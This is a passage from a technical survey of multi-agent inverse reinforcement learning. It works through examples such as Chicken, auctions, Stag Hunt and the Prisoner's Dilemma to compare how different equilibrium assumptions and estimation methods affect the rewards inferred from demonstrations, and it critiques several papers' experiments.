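The mistake would show up against new opponents. If driver 1 followed its inferred reward against someone who always swerves, it would still swerve and get 0, when going straight would get it 1. The error is worse for driver 2. Against an opponent who also goes straight, it would crash every time and get −10, when swerving would get it −1. Two cars trained on driver 2's inferred reward would always crash into each other.

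### Player-agnostic rationality

Fu and colleagues call their standard for rewards that must work with new partners player-agnostic rationality. With tolerance ε, it requires that, for every agent i and all policies π₋ᵢ of the others,

|max Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max Rᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)| < ε,

where Rᵢ* is the true reward and both maxima are over agent i's own policies. In Chicken, the best true payoff is 1 against a driver who swerves and −1 against a driver who goes straight. A reward that ignores the other driver gives the same best payoff in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

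The definition compares the best payoffs but not the actions that achieve them. Suppose action x is truly worth 1 and action y is worth 0, whatever the opponents do. An inferred reward that swaps the two values has the same maximum against every opponent, so it passes with any tolerance, yet it always makes the worse action optimal. Doubling a correct reward can make it fail, even though the optimal actions stay the same. A more useful test is to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure what it earns under the true one, as Fu and colleagues do in their auction experiments.

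### Auctions: when the rules supply the missing payoffs

One way to make an inferred reward stay accurate against new opponents is to restrict the forms it can take until only one reward fits the observed behavior. Auctions allow this because the researcher knows the rules. Given a bidder's valuation (what the item is worth to that bidder), the rules determine the bidder's payoff for every combination of bids, including those nobody made.

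In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder with valuation v who bids b and wins with probability P(b) earns (v − b)P(b) on average. At the best bid, the derivative of this expression is zero, so

v = b + P(b) / P′(b).

The researcher can estimate P from the rivals' bids. If a bid of 1 wins half the time and each additional 0.1 raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the valuation is 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2. The bid gives an equation whose only unknown is the valuation, whereas the demonstrated choices in Chicken gave only inequalities.

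Fu and colleagues simulated four bidders in first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The generalized version, which search engines use to sell advertising, has several slots, and each winner pays the next bid below their own. The bidders' valuations varied from auction to auction around means between 1 and 2. The inferred means approached the true ones in all three formats over 10 seeds, though some estimates in the second-price and generalized auctions overshot and then undershot. Fu and colleagues plot the errors in the inferred means as learning curves but give no final figures.

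They also softened the rules so that payoffs change smoothly with the bids. Bidder i wins with probability exp(bᵢ) / Σ exp(bⱼ), so with bids of 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2, the highest bidder wins only 39% of the time. Honest bidding is always optimal in a real second-price auction, but under the softened rules the highest bidder gains by bidding even more, as long as its valuation exceeds the second-highest bid. The results therefore show that the method works when it is given the softened rules, and are only indirect evidence about real auctions.

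To test transfer, Fu and colleagues inferred bidder 1's reward in a first-price auction and then lowered the mean valuations of its three rivals by 1. They compared two reward models, one whose only unknown was the mean valuation and one that was a flexible neural network. The oracle is the equilibrium strategy under the true valuations, and cloning reuses the oracle's strategy from the original auction. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff.

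| Strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.257 ± 0.005 | 0.464 ± 0.006 |
| Cloning | 0.208 ± 0.055 | 0.386 ± 0.117 |
| Neural-network reward | 0.223 ± 0.026 | 0.366 ± 0.050 |
| Valuation reward | 0.252 ± 0.010 | 0.458 ± 0.003 |

The valuation reward earns 98% of the oracle's payoff against the original rivals and 99% against the weaker ones, while the neural-network reward earns 87% and 79%. Both use the same demonstrations, Nash assumption and reduction, so the difference comes from the reward class rather than the solution concept.

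The cloning results are harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues say that cloning does worse in the new auction, but its share of the oracle's payoff is about the same in both auctions, at 81% and 83%. Its low payoff against the original rivals is also odd, because there cloning should reproduce the oracle's strategy.

### Stag Hunt: new equilibria from the inferred rewards

Such errors can also arise without the reduction. Rewards that depend on everyone's actions can represent the true game, but also many other games. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that even an inferrer with perfect knowledge of the policies and the dynamics can return rewards with a new equilibrium that performs very badly in the original game. An agent's regret can be on the order of 1/(1 − γ), so the agent may lose reward at every step of a long game.

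Their example is a Markov version of the Stag Hunt. If the two agents choose the same action in the starting state, they move to a state that rewards them from then on. If they choose differently, they move to a state without rewards and stay there, so a reoptimized policy that fails to coordinate once receives no later reward.

To measure how often this happens, Freihaut and Ramponi computed a Nash equilibrium of the game, inferred a reward that made it an equilibrium, and solved the game again with that reward. They counted the equilibria that the original game did not have, picked one equilibrium at random from the new list, and calculated its regret under the true rewards, repeating the process 10,000 times. The inferred rewards often produced new equilibria, and the average regret was clearly above zero. They then ran the same test with agents in a quantal response equilibrium, where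 each agent responds noisily to the other. No new pure equilibria appeared, and the inferred rewards correlated better with the true ones. The averages are shown only as bars, and the correlation scale ends at about 0.6, so even the better rewards were far from a perfect match.

Noise helps because, without it, the same behavior can fit opposite payoffs. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each hunts stag a quarter of the time, which makes the two choices equally good. Reversing the sign of every payoff leaves them equally good, so the same behavior is still an equilibrium. But the hunters now prefer to choose differently from each other, and the game has two new pure equilibria that give both hunters 0 under the true payoffs.

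With noisy hunters, reversing the signs of the payoffs would also reverse the predicted frequencies. At precision 1, both hunt stag about 94% of the time, but with reversed payoffs each would do so only 6% of the time against the same partner. Some games in which the hunters want to choose differently from each other still fit the observed frequencies. In these games, a hunter whose partner goes for hare must lose at least 46 points by also choosing hare, whereas the true payoffs give a gain of 1. An inferrer that limits rewards to between −10 and 10 would never return such a game, so ruling these games out depends on the limit as well as the noise.

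If the demonstration is a pure equilibrium, a new pure equilibrium is much harder to produce in a game this small. In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which both hunters hunt stag, but the inferred payoffs also allow an equilibrium where only one does. This new equilibrium depends on an exact tie. The hunter who switches to hare gets 2 either way, so the equilibrium would disappear if the payoff for hare were even slightly lower.

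The comparison between Nash and noisy play varies both the agents' behavior and the assumption used to infer their rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the better results partly to the demonstrations, since noisy agents try every action and reveal more of the payoff table. Separating this from the effect of the assumption would require testing each assumption on both kinds of play.

### After the dynamics change

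Freihaut and Ramponi also tested whether inferred rewards remain useful when the environment changes. Two agents, each with its own goal, learned a Nash equilibrium on a 3×3 board where every move succeeds. One method inferred rewards from samples of this behavior and used them to solve the game again, while cloning copied the policies. To choose among rewards that explained the behavior equally well, the first method started from random rewards and favored large gaps between the demonstrated actions and the alternatives.

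On the original board, cloning had lower regret when there were few samples. Freihaut and Ramponi then made upward moves from some cells succeed only half the time, and cloning still did reasonably well. When they instead placed an obstacle in the middle, the cloned agent 1 kept hitting it and never reached its goal, which gave the maximum regret. The inferred rewards did better on the changed boards, especially with more samples.

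This looks more encouraging than Chicken, but the test makes a different kind of change. It changes the rules and leaves the goals where they were, and the demonstrations had already shown the agents reaching those goals. An agent that knows its goal and the new rules can plan a way around an obstacle. The experiment did not introduce partners with different aims, which would test the parts of the reward that depend on the other agent.

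### Learning from more than one opponent

Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same agent play against different opponents. In a one-shot game with noisy best response and a known precision, play against one opponent policy reveals only payoff differences averaged over the opponent's actions, but each new opponent policy gives another equation. If the opponent has m actions, m sufficiently different policies determine every payoff difference that matters for agent i's choices, so two policies are enough in Chicken.

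Freihaut and Ramponi prove a related result for Markov games in which the reward is a sum of parts, one for each agent's action. Chicken does not meet this condition. Going straight is 1 better than swerving when the other driver swerves and 9 worse when the other driver goes straight, but the difference would be the same in both cases if the reward were such a sum.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds noisily. It measures how much the leader loses, under the true rewards, by planning with an inferred reward for the follower. It proves that for some games, no algorithm that sees the follower respond to only one fixed leader policy can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half, however many responses it records.

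Their own algorithm chooses leader policies that should reveal the most about the follower, and its expected loss shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of responses. In a simulated anti-poaching game, where rangers lead and poachers follow, it matched or beat every alternative over 50 seeds, including some that had the advantage of learning from solver-supplied equilibrium play.

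Similar behavior is therefore good evidence that two rewards agree about the choices the agents faced against the opponents they met, but weak evidence about the rest of the payoff table. Different behavior does not prove that the rewards differ, since two solvers can pick different equilibria of the same game.

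## Exact equilibrium or noisy best response

If an inference method assumes an exact equilibrium, one careless action in the demonstrations can rule out the true rewards. Noisy best response allows for mistakes, which is why Yu and colleagues prefer it to Nash and correlated equilibrium. Researchers who change the solution concept usually change the estimation method too, so it is harder to show that allowing for mistakes also improves the inferred rewards.

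### Two adversarial methods on the same demonstrations

Yu and colleagues built multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL) on their logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium, in which each agent responds noisily to the others' current actions. They set the precision to 1. Ideally, they would choose the rewards that make the demonstrated joint actions most probable, but the long-run distribution of joint actions has no closed form. They therefore multiply together, for all agents, the probability of each agent's action given what the others did:

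πᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ) = exp Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) / Σ exp Qᵢ(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Statisticians call this product a pseudolikelihood. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations from such an equilibrium, maximizing the pseudolikelihood leads to the same rewards as maximizing the true likelihood.

In large games, they approximate this maximization by adversarial training. Each agent has a policy qᵢ and a discriminator Dᵢ, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations rather than from the policy. The discriminator has a special form,

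Dᵢ(s, a) = exp fᵢ(s, a) / (exp fᵢ(s, a) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)),

and training adjusts fᵢ to maximize

E_demo[log Dᵢ] + E_q[log(1 − Dᵢ)],

where the first average is over the demonstrations and the second over the policies' own behavior. The policy in turn maximizes the average of

log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ) = fᵢ(s, a) − log qᵢ(aᵢ | s),

so it seeks high values of fᵢ and also gains from acting randomly. To separate the reward from reward shaping, Yu and colleagues write fᵢ as gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s) and take gᵢ as the inferred reward.

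The comparison method is MA-GAIL, the adversarial imitation method from the Keep-Away experiment. Yu and colleagues say it is based on Nash equilibrium. Its discriminators have the same kind of objective as MA-AIRL's but no special form. In both methods, once the policies match the demonstrations, the optimal discriminator always outputs 1/2. An MA-GAIL discriminator then contains no information about the reward. In MA-AIRL, Dᵢ = 1/2 implies exp fᵢ = qᵢ, so fᵢ is the logarithm of the demonstrated policy and still contains information about the reward.

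Yu and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated tasks. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker and a listener cooperate to reach a particular landmark. The third task is a version of Keep-Away in which the adversary doesn't know the runner's target. Both methods started from cloned policies and received 200 episodes of 50 steps from demonstrators trained on the true rewards. The table gives the correlations between the inferred and true rewards, using log Dᵢ as MA-GAIL's inferred reward.

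| Task | Measure | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, average over agents | Pearson | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| | Spearman | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication, average over agents | Pearson | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| | Spearman | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-Away, runner | Pearson | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| | Spearman | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Keep-Away, adversary | Pearson | 0.392 | 0.667 |
| | Spearman | 0.653 | 0.907 |

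MA-AIRL has the higher correlation in every row. In the cooperative tasks, its inferred rewards for different agents also correlate strongly with one another, although its inputs don't specify that the agents share a reward.

The learned policies differ much less:

| Average return | Navigation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
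| Random policies | −391.3 | −125.8 |

In communication, the gap between the methods is under 0.1, while the reported spread across random seeds is about 1.6. In Keep-Away, Yu and colleagues paired each learned agent with a demonstrator. The MA-AIRL runner scored −6.79 and the MA-GAIL runner −6.98, with a spread of about 0.3, compared with −6.80 when both agents were demonstrators. The methods differ most clearly in the adversary's role, where the demonstrating runner scored −6.92 against the MA-GAIL adversary and −7.37 against the MA-AIRL adversary. Yu and colleagues count the lower score as a success for MA-AIRL, but the MA-GAIL adversary is the closer imitation, because its result is nearer to the demonstrating adversary's −6.80.

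### Why the discriminator could explain the gain

The two methods use different forms of discriminator, and that alone could produce the gap in correlation, so these results do not show that noisy best response describes the demonstrators better than Nash equilibrium does. If MA-GAIL trained perfectly, its inferred reward would be log(1/2), about −0.69, in every situation, and a constant cannot correlate with anything. In Yu and colleagues' training curves for navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation starts high and falls sharply as training continues, while MA-AIRL's stays high, which fits this explanation. MA-GAIL's scores in the table therefore depend on when training stopped.

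A fairer test would keep the special discriminator and change only the solution concept. Yu and colleagues took that discriminator from a single-agent method, so they could have run the single-agent version for each agent with the others fixed at their demonstrated policies. They could also have generated some demonstrations from their own equilibrium concept and some from an exact Nash equilibrium. Instead, they trained their demonstrators with ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not guarantee either equilibrium.

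The practical algorithm also drops the most distinctive part of the solution concept, which is that agent i responds to the others' current actions. The policy qᵢ(aᵢ | s) depends only on the state. If the discriminators settle at 1/2, fᵢ equals log qᵢ(aᵢ | s), so it cannot depend on the others' actions either.

In the Chicken example, each independent driver goes straight 20% of the time, whatever the other does. At precision 1, the inferred payoff for going straight is therefore ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to swerving, in both columns of the payoff table. The true difference is +1 if the other driver swerves and −9 if the other goes straight. The exact pseudolikelihood gives the same answer as the practical algorithm, because under this concept, if drivers never react to each other, the payoff difference can't depend on what the other does. Quantal response equilibrium restricts only the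 average difference, so it allows the difference to vary with the other driver's action. The choice between these two versions of noisy best response can therefore determine whether the inferred rewards show any conflict between the drivers.

The theory is also better justified when agents share a reward, because their response probabilities are then always consistent with a single joint distribution. With opposing rewards, they may be only approximately consistent with one. As this would suggest, MA-AIRL's correlations are mostly lower in Keep-Away than in the cooperative tasks. But MA-GAIL's are lower there too, so the reason may be that Keep-Away is a harder task.

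### Noisy best response without a discriminator

A later comparison shows how much the estimation method matters when the solution concept stays nearly the same. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) proposes MAMQL, which also assumes noisy best response but has no discriminators. The paper attributes its equilibrium condition to Yu and colleagues, although MAMQL's condition averages over the other agents' actions, as quantal response does.

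For each agent, MAMQL learns Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), the average value of an action given how the others play. At precision 1, the logit formula turns this into a policy, and the value of a state is

Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ).

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives the average reward for the action:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)].

MAMQL then minimizes

(1 − γ) E[Vᵢ(s₀)] − E_demo[φ(R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))], with φ(x) = x − x²/4,

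where s₀ is the starting state. The second term raises the rewards of demonstrated actions, and the first keeps values from rising everywhere. Because φ peaks at x = 2, the objective discourages rewards above that level for demonstrated actions, so φ is part of the tie-breaking rule. A last step fits a reward Rᵢ(s, a) that depends on everyone's actions and has the right average. Many such rewards exist, and a penalty helps choose among them.

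Haynam and colleagues tested the method on three games:

- In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own color, or stand on purple gems at the same time for six times the reward.
- In Overcooked, two cooks share a reward of 10 for each onion soup delivered.
- In Highway, four cars cross an intersection. Each gets 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision.

The baselines include two versions of IQ-Learn, the single-agent method whose objective MAMQL adapts. One version learns separately for each agent, while the joint version learns values that depend on all agents' actions. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

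| | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Joint IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Separate IQ-Learn | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL and MA-AIRL both assume noisy best response, but MAMQL is the best of the learning methods in Gems and Highway and MA-AIRL is the worst. Separate IQ-Learn, which ignores the strategic problem, beats MA-AIRL in both games. A researcher who compared only Separate IQ-Learn and MA-AIRL might conclude that modeling the other agents makes the results worse.

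MA-AIRL's results may understate what it can do. It does worse than cloning in Gems and Highway, but Haynam and colleagues don't mention starting it from cloned policies, as Yu and colleagues did, though they did tune the methods' settings. They also report that MA-AIRL took an average of 100,000 episodes to converge in all three games, which looks more like a training limit than a measurement. MAMQL took between 4,000 and 13,000 episodes.

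The comparison between MAMQL and the two versions of IQ-Learn is more informative, since all three use a similar objective. In Overcooked, their returns are 13.23, 8.48 and 0, so the treatment of the other agents matters a great deal. Which part of that treatment is responsible is less clear, because separate IQ-Learn and MAMQL both learn values for the agent's own actions, and the paper does not specify how the partners behave while separate IQ-Learn trains. All three methods use the same logit formula, so the differences between them provide no evidence about exact versus noisy play.

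Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL's inferred rewards have a mean squared error 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. Unlike the correlations that Yu and colleagues report, mean squared error depends on the scale of the rewards, so the two papers' reward results are not directly comparable.

### Why payoffs and precision can change together

Yu and colleagues set the precision to 1 and say this loses no generality, because the size of the rewards can make up for it. Virk and colleagues consider the case where the researcher needs to know that size. They use the temperature τ, the inverse of the precision. In a one-shot game, only the ratio of payoffs to temperature affects behavior, so careful players with small payoffs can behave exactly like erratic players with large ones.

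Longer games have the same ambiguity. In Virk and colleagues' model, each state's value includes the players' average payoff plus τ times a measure of how random their choices are. Multiplying the rewards and τ by the same number k multiplies every value by k but doesn't change the choice probabilities.

To estimate both quantities, Virk and colleagues write each payoff as a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The logit equations for all actions of both players then become

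Xθ = τy,

where X contains average differences in features between actions and y contains the logarithms of the ratios between the actions' probabilities. Replacing θ and τ with kθ and kτ satisfies the same equations. Virk and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖ = C. For a unique answer, the equations must also be able to distinguish all the features.

Least squares first finds the ratio θ/τ, and the assumed length C of θ then determines θ and τ separately. Suppose the ratio is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. With C = 1, the temperature τ is 1/0.5 = 2 and the weights θ are (0.6, 0.8). With C = 5, the temperature is 10 and the weights are (3, 4). The relative importance of the two features is the same in both cases.

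### What happens when the precision is wrong

In their main test of assuming the wrong temperature, Virk and colleagues generated random zero-sum games with ten actions per player and five features. The true temperature was 2 and the true weight vector had length 1. They drew 10,000 joint actions from the equilibrium and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Temperature used | Average error in θ | Standard deviation |
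|---|---|---|
| Estimated, given ‖θ‖ = 1 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| 2 (true) | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 1.045 | 0.124 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves the length of the inferred weight vector, which gives an error of 0.5 even if its direction is correct. Assuming twice the true temperature doubles the length and gives an error of 1. The small remaining errors are about what the sampling error in the second row would produce after the same rescaling.

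Inference with an estimated temperature does slightly better than inference with the true one because it is given the exact length of θ. It can only get the direction wrong, while inference given the true temperature can get both length and direction wrong. The method is therefore not entirely blind, since the researcher has to know the size of the payoffs instead of the precision. Virk and colleagues also tried assumed lengths between a tenth and ten times the true one. The error in direction stayed low, and the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length.

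An error in the scale of the inferred rewards is harmless for some purposes. Multiplying all the payoffs of a zero-sum game by a positive number leaves the minimax strategies unchanged, so an agent that computes exact minimax strategies from the inferred rewards plays the same way whatever temperature was assumed in the inference.

The assumed temperature does matter when the researcher adds a payoff of known size, such as a fine or a subsidy. Suppose that, for a player facing a fixed opponent, action *a* is worth 2 more than action *b*. At a temperature of 2, the player chooses *a* 73% of the time. An inferrer that assumes a temperature of 1 infers an advantage of 1 from this behavior. If the researcher then pays the player 1 for choosing *b*, the inferrer predicts a 50–50 split. But the player still prefers *a* by 1 and, at temperature 2, chooses it 62% of the time. The known payoffs in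 Chicken had a similar effect.

Virk and colleagues also assume that both players have the same temperature. This assumption is partly testable in their zero-sum games. If one player were more erratic, that player's choices would imply smaller payoffs than the opponent's choices would. With nine equations for each player and only five features, the two sets of estimates would disagree. In a general-sum game with separate payoffs for each player, a researcher could mistake a difference in temperature for a difference in payoffs, and so misjudge how much one player has at stake relative to the other.

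### Noisy records of an exact equilibrium

A researcher can also keep the assumption of exact Nash equilibrium but use an inferrer that tolerates small violations. How the inferrer measures a violation then matters. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) compares two measures for games in which players choose quantities rather than actions from a list.

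Let x̂ be the observed choices and Uᵢ(x; θ) player i's payoff under candidate parameters θ. The established method uses a variational inequality, a condition on the slopes of the payoffs at the observed point. Its loss is

ℓ_VI = max Σ (slope of Uᵢ at x̂) · (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ),

where the maximum is over all feasible choices x and the slope is with respect to player i's own choice. The alternative adds up what each player could actually gain by deviating:

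ℓ_sub = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂; θ)].

This is the sum of the players' regrets under the inferred payoffs. When each payoff is concave in the player's own choice, as Feik and colleagues assume, both losses are zero exactly when x̂ is a Nash equilibrium. The two methods therefore use the same solution concept and differ only in how they penalize departures from it.

Suppose that, given its rivals' output, a firm earns 4x − x² from producing x units and can produce up to 5. Its best output is 2. If a measurement error turns this into 1.9, the firm appears to miss a gain of only 0.01. The slope-based loss takes the slope at 1.9, which is 0.2, and extends it all the way to 5 units, which gives 0.2 · 3.1 = 0.62. If the recorded output is 1.8, the missed gain is 0.04 and the slope-based loss is 1.28. Doubling the error quadruples the missed gain and roughly doubles the slope-based loss,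 but the slope-based loss is much larger both times. It can therefore penalize the true parameters heavily for small errors in the data.

In general, the slopes overstate the gains from deviating when payoffs are concave, so ℓ_sub is never larger than ℓ_VI. Feik and colleagues also relate ℓ_sub to the prediction error ℓ_pred, the squared distance between the observed choices and the nearest predicted equilibrium:

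(μ − L/2) ℓ_pred ≤ ℓ_sub ≤ ℓ_VI.

μ measures how strongly the players' incentives change with their joint choice, and L is an upper limit on how sharply each player's own payoff curves. If μ is greater than L/2, a small ℓ_sub guarantees good predictions. Otherwise, the lower bound is uninformative.

### The Cournot experiment

Feik and colleagues tested both losses on Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total supply rises. Twenty firms sell in seven markets, but each firm can enter only some of them. Firm i's profit in market k is

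xᵢₖ(αₖ + δₖsₖ − βᵢₖQₖ) − cᵢₖxᵢₖ − (γᵢ/2)xᵢₖ²,

where Qₖ is the total supply and sₖ a known signal that shifts demand. The inferrer has to estimate all the Greek letters and the costs cᵢₖ.

They generated 50 such games and computed equilibria for 20 training and 50 test situations in each. They then added Gaussian noise to the training equilibria and moved any infeasible quantities back within the firms' capacities. A noise level of η = 0.05 means the typical error is at most about 5% of the overall size of the equilibrium quantities.

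With almost no noise, both methods predict the test equilibria nearly perfectly. As the noise grows, the variational-inequality method stays accurate until η is around 0.05, then its median prediction error rises sharply. The deviation-based method gets worse gradually and remains accurate at considerably higher noise levels. Feik and colleagues plot these errors but do not report numerical values.

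Without noise, more training situations improve the two methods almost equally, but with high noise they improve the deviation-based method and make the variational-inequality method worse. Feik and colleagues attribute this to flattened payoffs. When no parameters fit all the observations, an inferrer can still reduce ℓ_VI by making every slope close to zero. The firms then have little reason to prefer one quantity to another, so the fit looks good but the predictions are poor. In support of this explanation, the estimate of μ in the fitted models collapses at about the same noise level as the predictions.

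Feik and colleagues point out that an inferrer can make good predictions without having found the true parameters. In the profit formula, for example, raising the baseline price αₖ and every firm's cost in market k by the same amount leaves all profits unchanged, so no observations can distinguish the original parameters from the raised ones.

This freedom also affects the normalization. Multiplying all parameters by a number scales both losses, and Feik and colleagues suggest fixing the scale by requiring nonnegative parameters that add up to 1. But a model in which each baseline price equals the costs and all other parameters are zero satisfies that requirement, and it makes all profits and both losses zero. A tie-breaking rule, such as a lower limit on how fast prices fall with supply, has to exclude this solution, and the advantage of one loss over the other could depend on that rule.

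The advantage also disappears in payoff tables. Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are equal when payoffs are linear, and a player's average payoff in a table is linear in their own action probabilities. In Chicken, for example, ℓ_VI and ℓ_sub are equal, so either can be used.

The deviation-based loss is closely related to noisy best response. Under the logit formula with precision λ, the negative log probability of an action, given what the others did, is

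log Σ exp(λUᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) − λUᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

As λ grows, this divided by λ approaches the largest gain from deviating. Summing that gain over the agents gives ℓ_sub. For fixed payoffs, the loss that Feik and colleagues derive from exact Nash equilibrium is therefore the high-precision limit of the pseudolikelihood that Yu and colleagues derive from noisy play. Both penalize a mistake only slightly if it barely lowers the agent's payoff.

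The firms in the Cournot data play exact equilibria, and errors are added afterwards regardless of what they would cost the firms. A noisy-best-response inferrer would therefore have the wrong model of these data. Feik and colleagues did not include one, so the experiment leaves open whether modeling the noise explicitly would do better than a tolerant version of Nash.

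## A common goal or self-interested agents

Agents may cooperate because one controller directs them, because cooperating benefits each of them, or because they care about one another. All three explanations can fit the same behavior, but they imply different rewards. The choice of explanation matters most when self-interested agents later replace the original ones.

### Two players who always cooperate

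In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players meet only once, so neither has to fear retaliation.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a researcher watches many such pairs, and every player always cooperates. The researcher knows the payoffs 3, 1 and 0 but not the temptation payoff T, which a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. The true value of T is 5.

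Under centralized control, the players maximize their total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, T if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperation maximizes this total as long as T ≤ 6, so the true payoffs are consistent with cooperation. Under Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by defecting alone, so T ≤ 3. This bound excludes the true value of T and removes the dilemma.

A researcher can also keep Nash equilibrium but assume that each player adds w times the other's payoff to its own. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth T, so

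T ≤ 3(1 + w).

With T = 5, the weight w must be at least 2/3. At w = 0, the limit on T is 3, as in the ordinary Nash case, and at w = 1 it is 6, as with a central controller. The behavior provides one inequality for two unknowns, so more concern for the other player can always offset a higher temptation.

The next table shows what happens if two self-interested players enter each inferred game.

| Explanation | Example that fits | Prediction for self-interested players |
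|---|---|---|
| Centralized control | T = 5 | Both defect and get 1 each |
| Nash, self-interested | T = 2 | Both cooperate or both defect |
| Nash, with concern for the other | T = 5, w = 2/3 | Both defect once w is set to 0 |

In the second row, a researcher who assumes that players pick the equilibrium with the highest total would predict cooperation, but the real players would defect. Assuming centralized control allows the right prediction but doesn't guarantee it, because T = 2 also satisfies that assumption's condition. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines whether the inferred game contains a dilemma.

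Assuming that the players choose noisily does not remove the ambiguity. If they cooperated 90% of the time, noisy best response at precision 1 would replace the inequality with an equation in T and w. That equation would hold for T = 0.45 with w = 0, T = 3.75 with w = 1, and T = 5 with w = 1.32.

A partner who always defects would reveal more. A self-interested player with T = 2 would switch to defecting, which earns 1 instead of 0. A player with T = 5 and w = 2/3 would keep cooperating, because the partner's 5 points are worth 3.33 to that player and mutual defection is worth 1.67.

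The opposite mistake is possible if both players always defect. The true payoffs satisfy the Nash condition, since cooperating alone would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0. Centralized inference, however, requires mutual defection to maximize the total payoff. If the payoff for mutual defection is the unknown, the inferred value must be at least 3.

### The first centralized inferrer

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) assumed that a controller maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. To choose among the rewards that fit the behavior, they used the same kind of margin rule as the decentralized Nash baseline in the grid games. They did not also infer rewards under a Nash assumption, so their experiment does not compare the two assumptions. Reddy and colleagues, who proposed that baseline, also describe only one method in their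 abstract.

Natarajan and colleagues simulated traffic signals at four intersections. Each signal observes whether traffic is low, medium or high in four configurations, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states, and chooses which configuration gets a green light. The four signals together have about 43 million joint states, too many for the linear program. The researchers therefore weighted all signals equally and inferred each signal's reward separately, as a single-agent problem. A controller then used the inferred rewards to coordinate the signals.

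The demonstrations came from hand-written priority rules, such as serving the first direction whenever its traffic was high. With up to about 8,000 examples, the learned policy increasingly matched these rules. With more examples, it departed from them and kept far fewer cars waiting. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their method learned the correct reward and improved on the expert. But the rules had no underlying reward to compare with the inferred one, and if the rules were optimal under the inferred reward, no policy could score higher than them under it. The shorter queues show that the inferred rewards were useful for controlling traffic, but not that they matched what the demonstrators wanted.

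### A crowd as one optimizer

*Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison. A mean field game describes a very large number of identical agents. Each agent's reward r(s, a, μ) depends on its own state s, its own action a, and the mean field μ, which is the distribution of all agents over the states. μ changes when all agents change policy, but one agent is too small a share of the population to change it alone.

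An older method, population-level inference, treats the whole crowd as a single decision-maker. Its state is μ, its action is the policy that all agents follow, and its reward is the agents' average reward. Write J(μ, π) for the expected return of an agent that follows π while the crowd follows μ, and mark the demonstrations with E. Population-level inference looks for a reward that maximizes

J(μᴱ, πᴱ) − max J(μ, π),

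where the maximum is over every policy π together with the crowd μ that results when everyone adopts it. Chen and colleagues propose individual-level inference, which maximizes

J(μᴱ, πᴱ) − max J(μᴱ, π).

The first objective is centralized control. The second is Nash equilibrium for a crowd, where the crowd's behavior stays fixed while one agent deviates. The passive-environment assumption is accurate in this second case.

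Chen and colleagues show that the population-level method is valid when the demonstrations maximize the average reward, which they call a social optimum. They also claim that a unique equilibrium is always a social optimum, but this is false in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player a reward of 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the safer condition that the demonstrated equilibrium must maximize the average reward. Individual-level inference rules out the true rewards unless the demonstrations are an equilibrium, so both methods are correctly specified only when the behavior is both an equilibrium and a social optimum.

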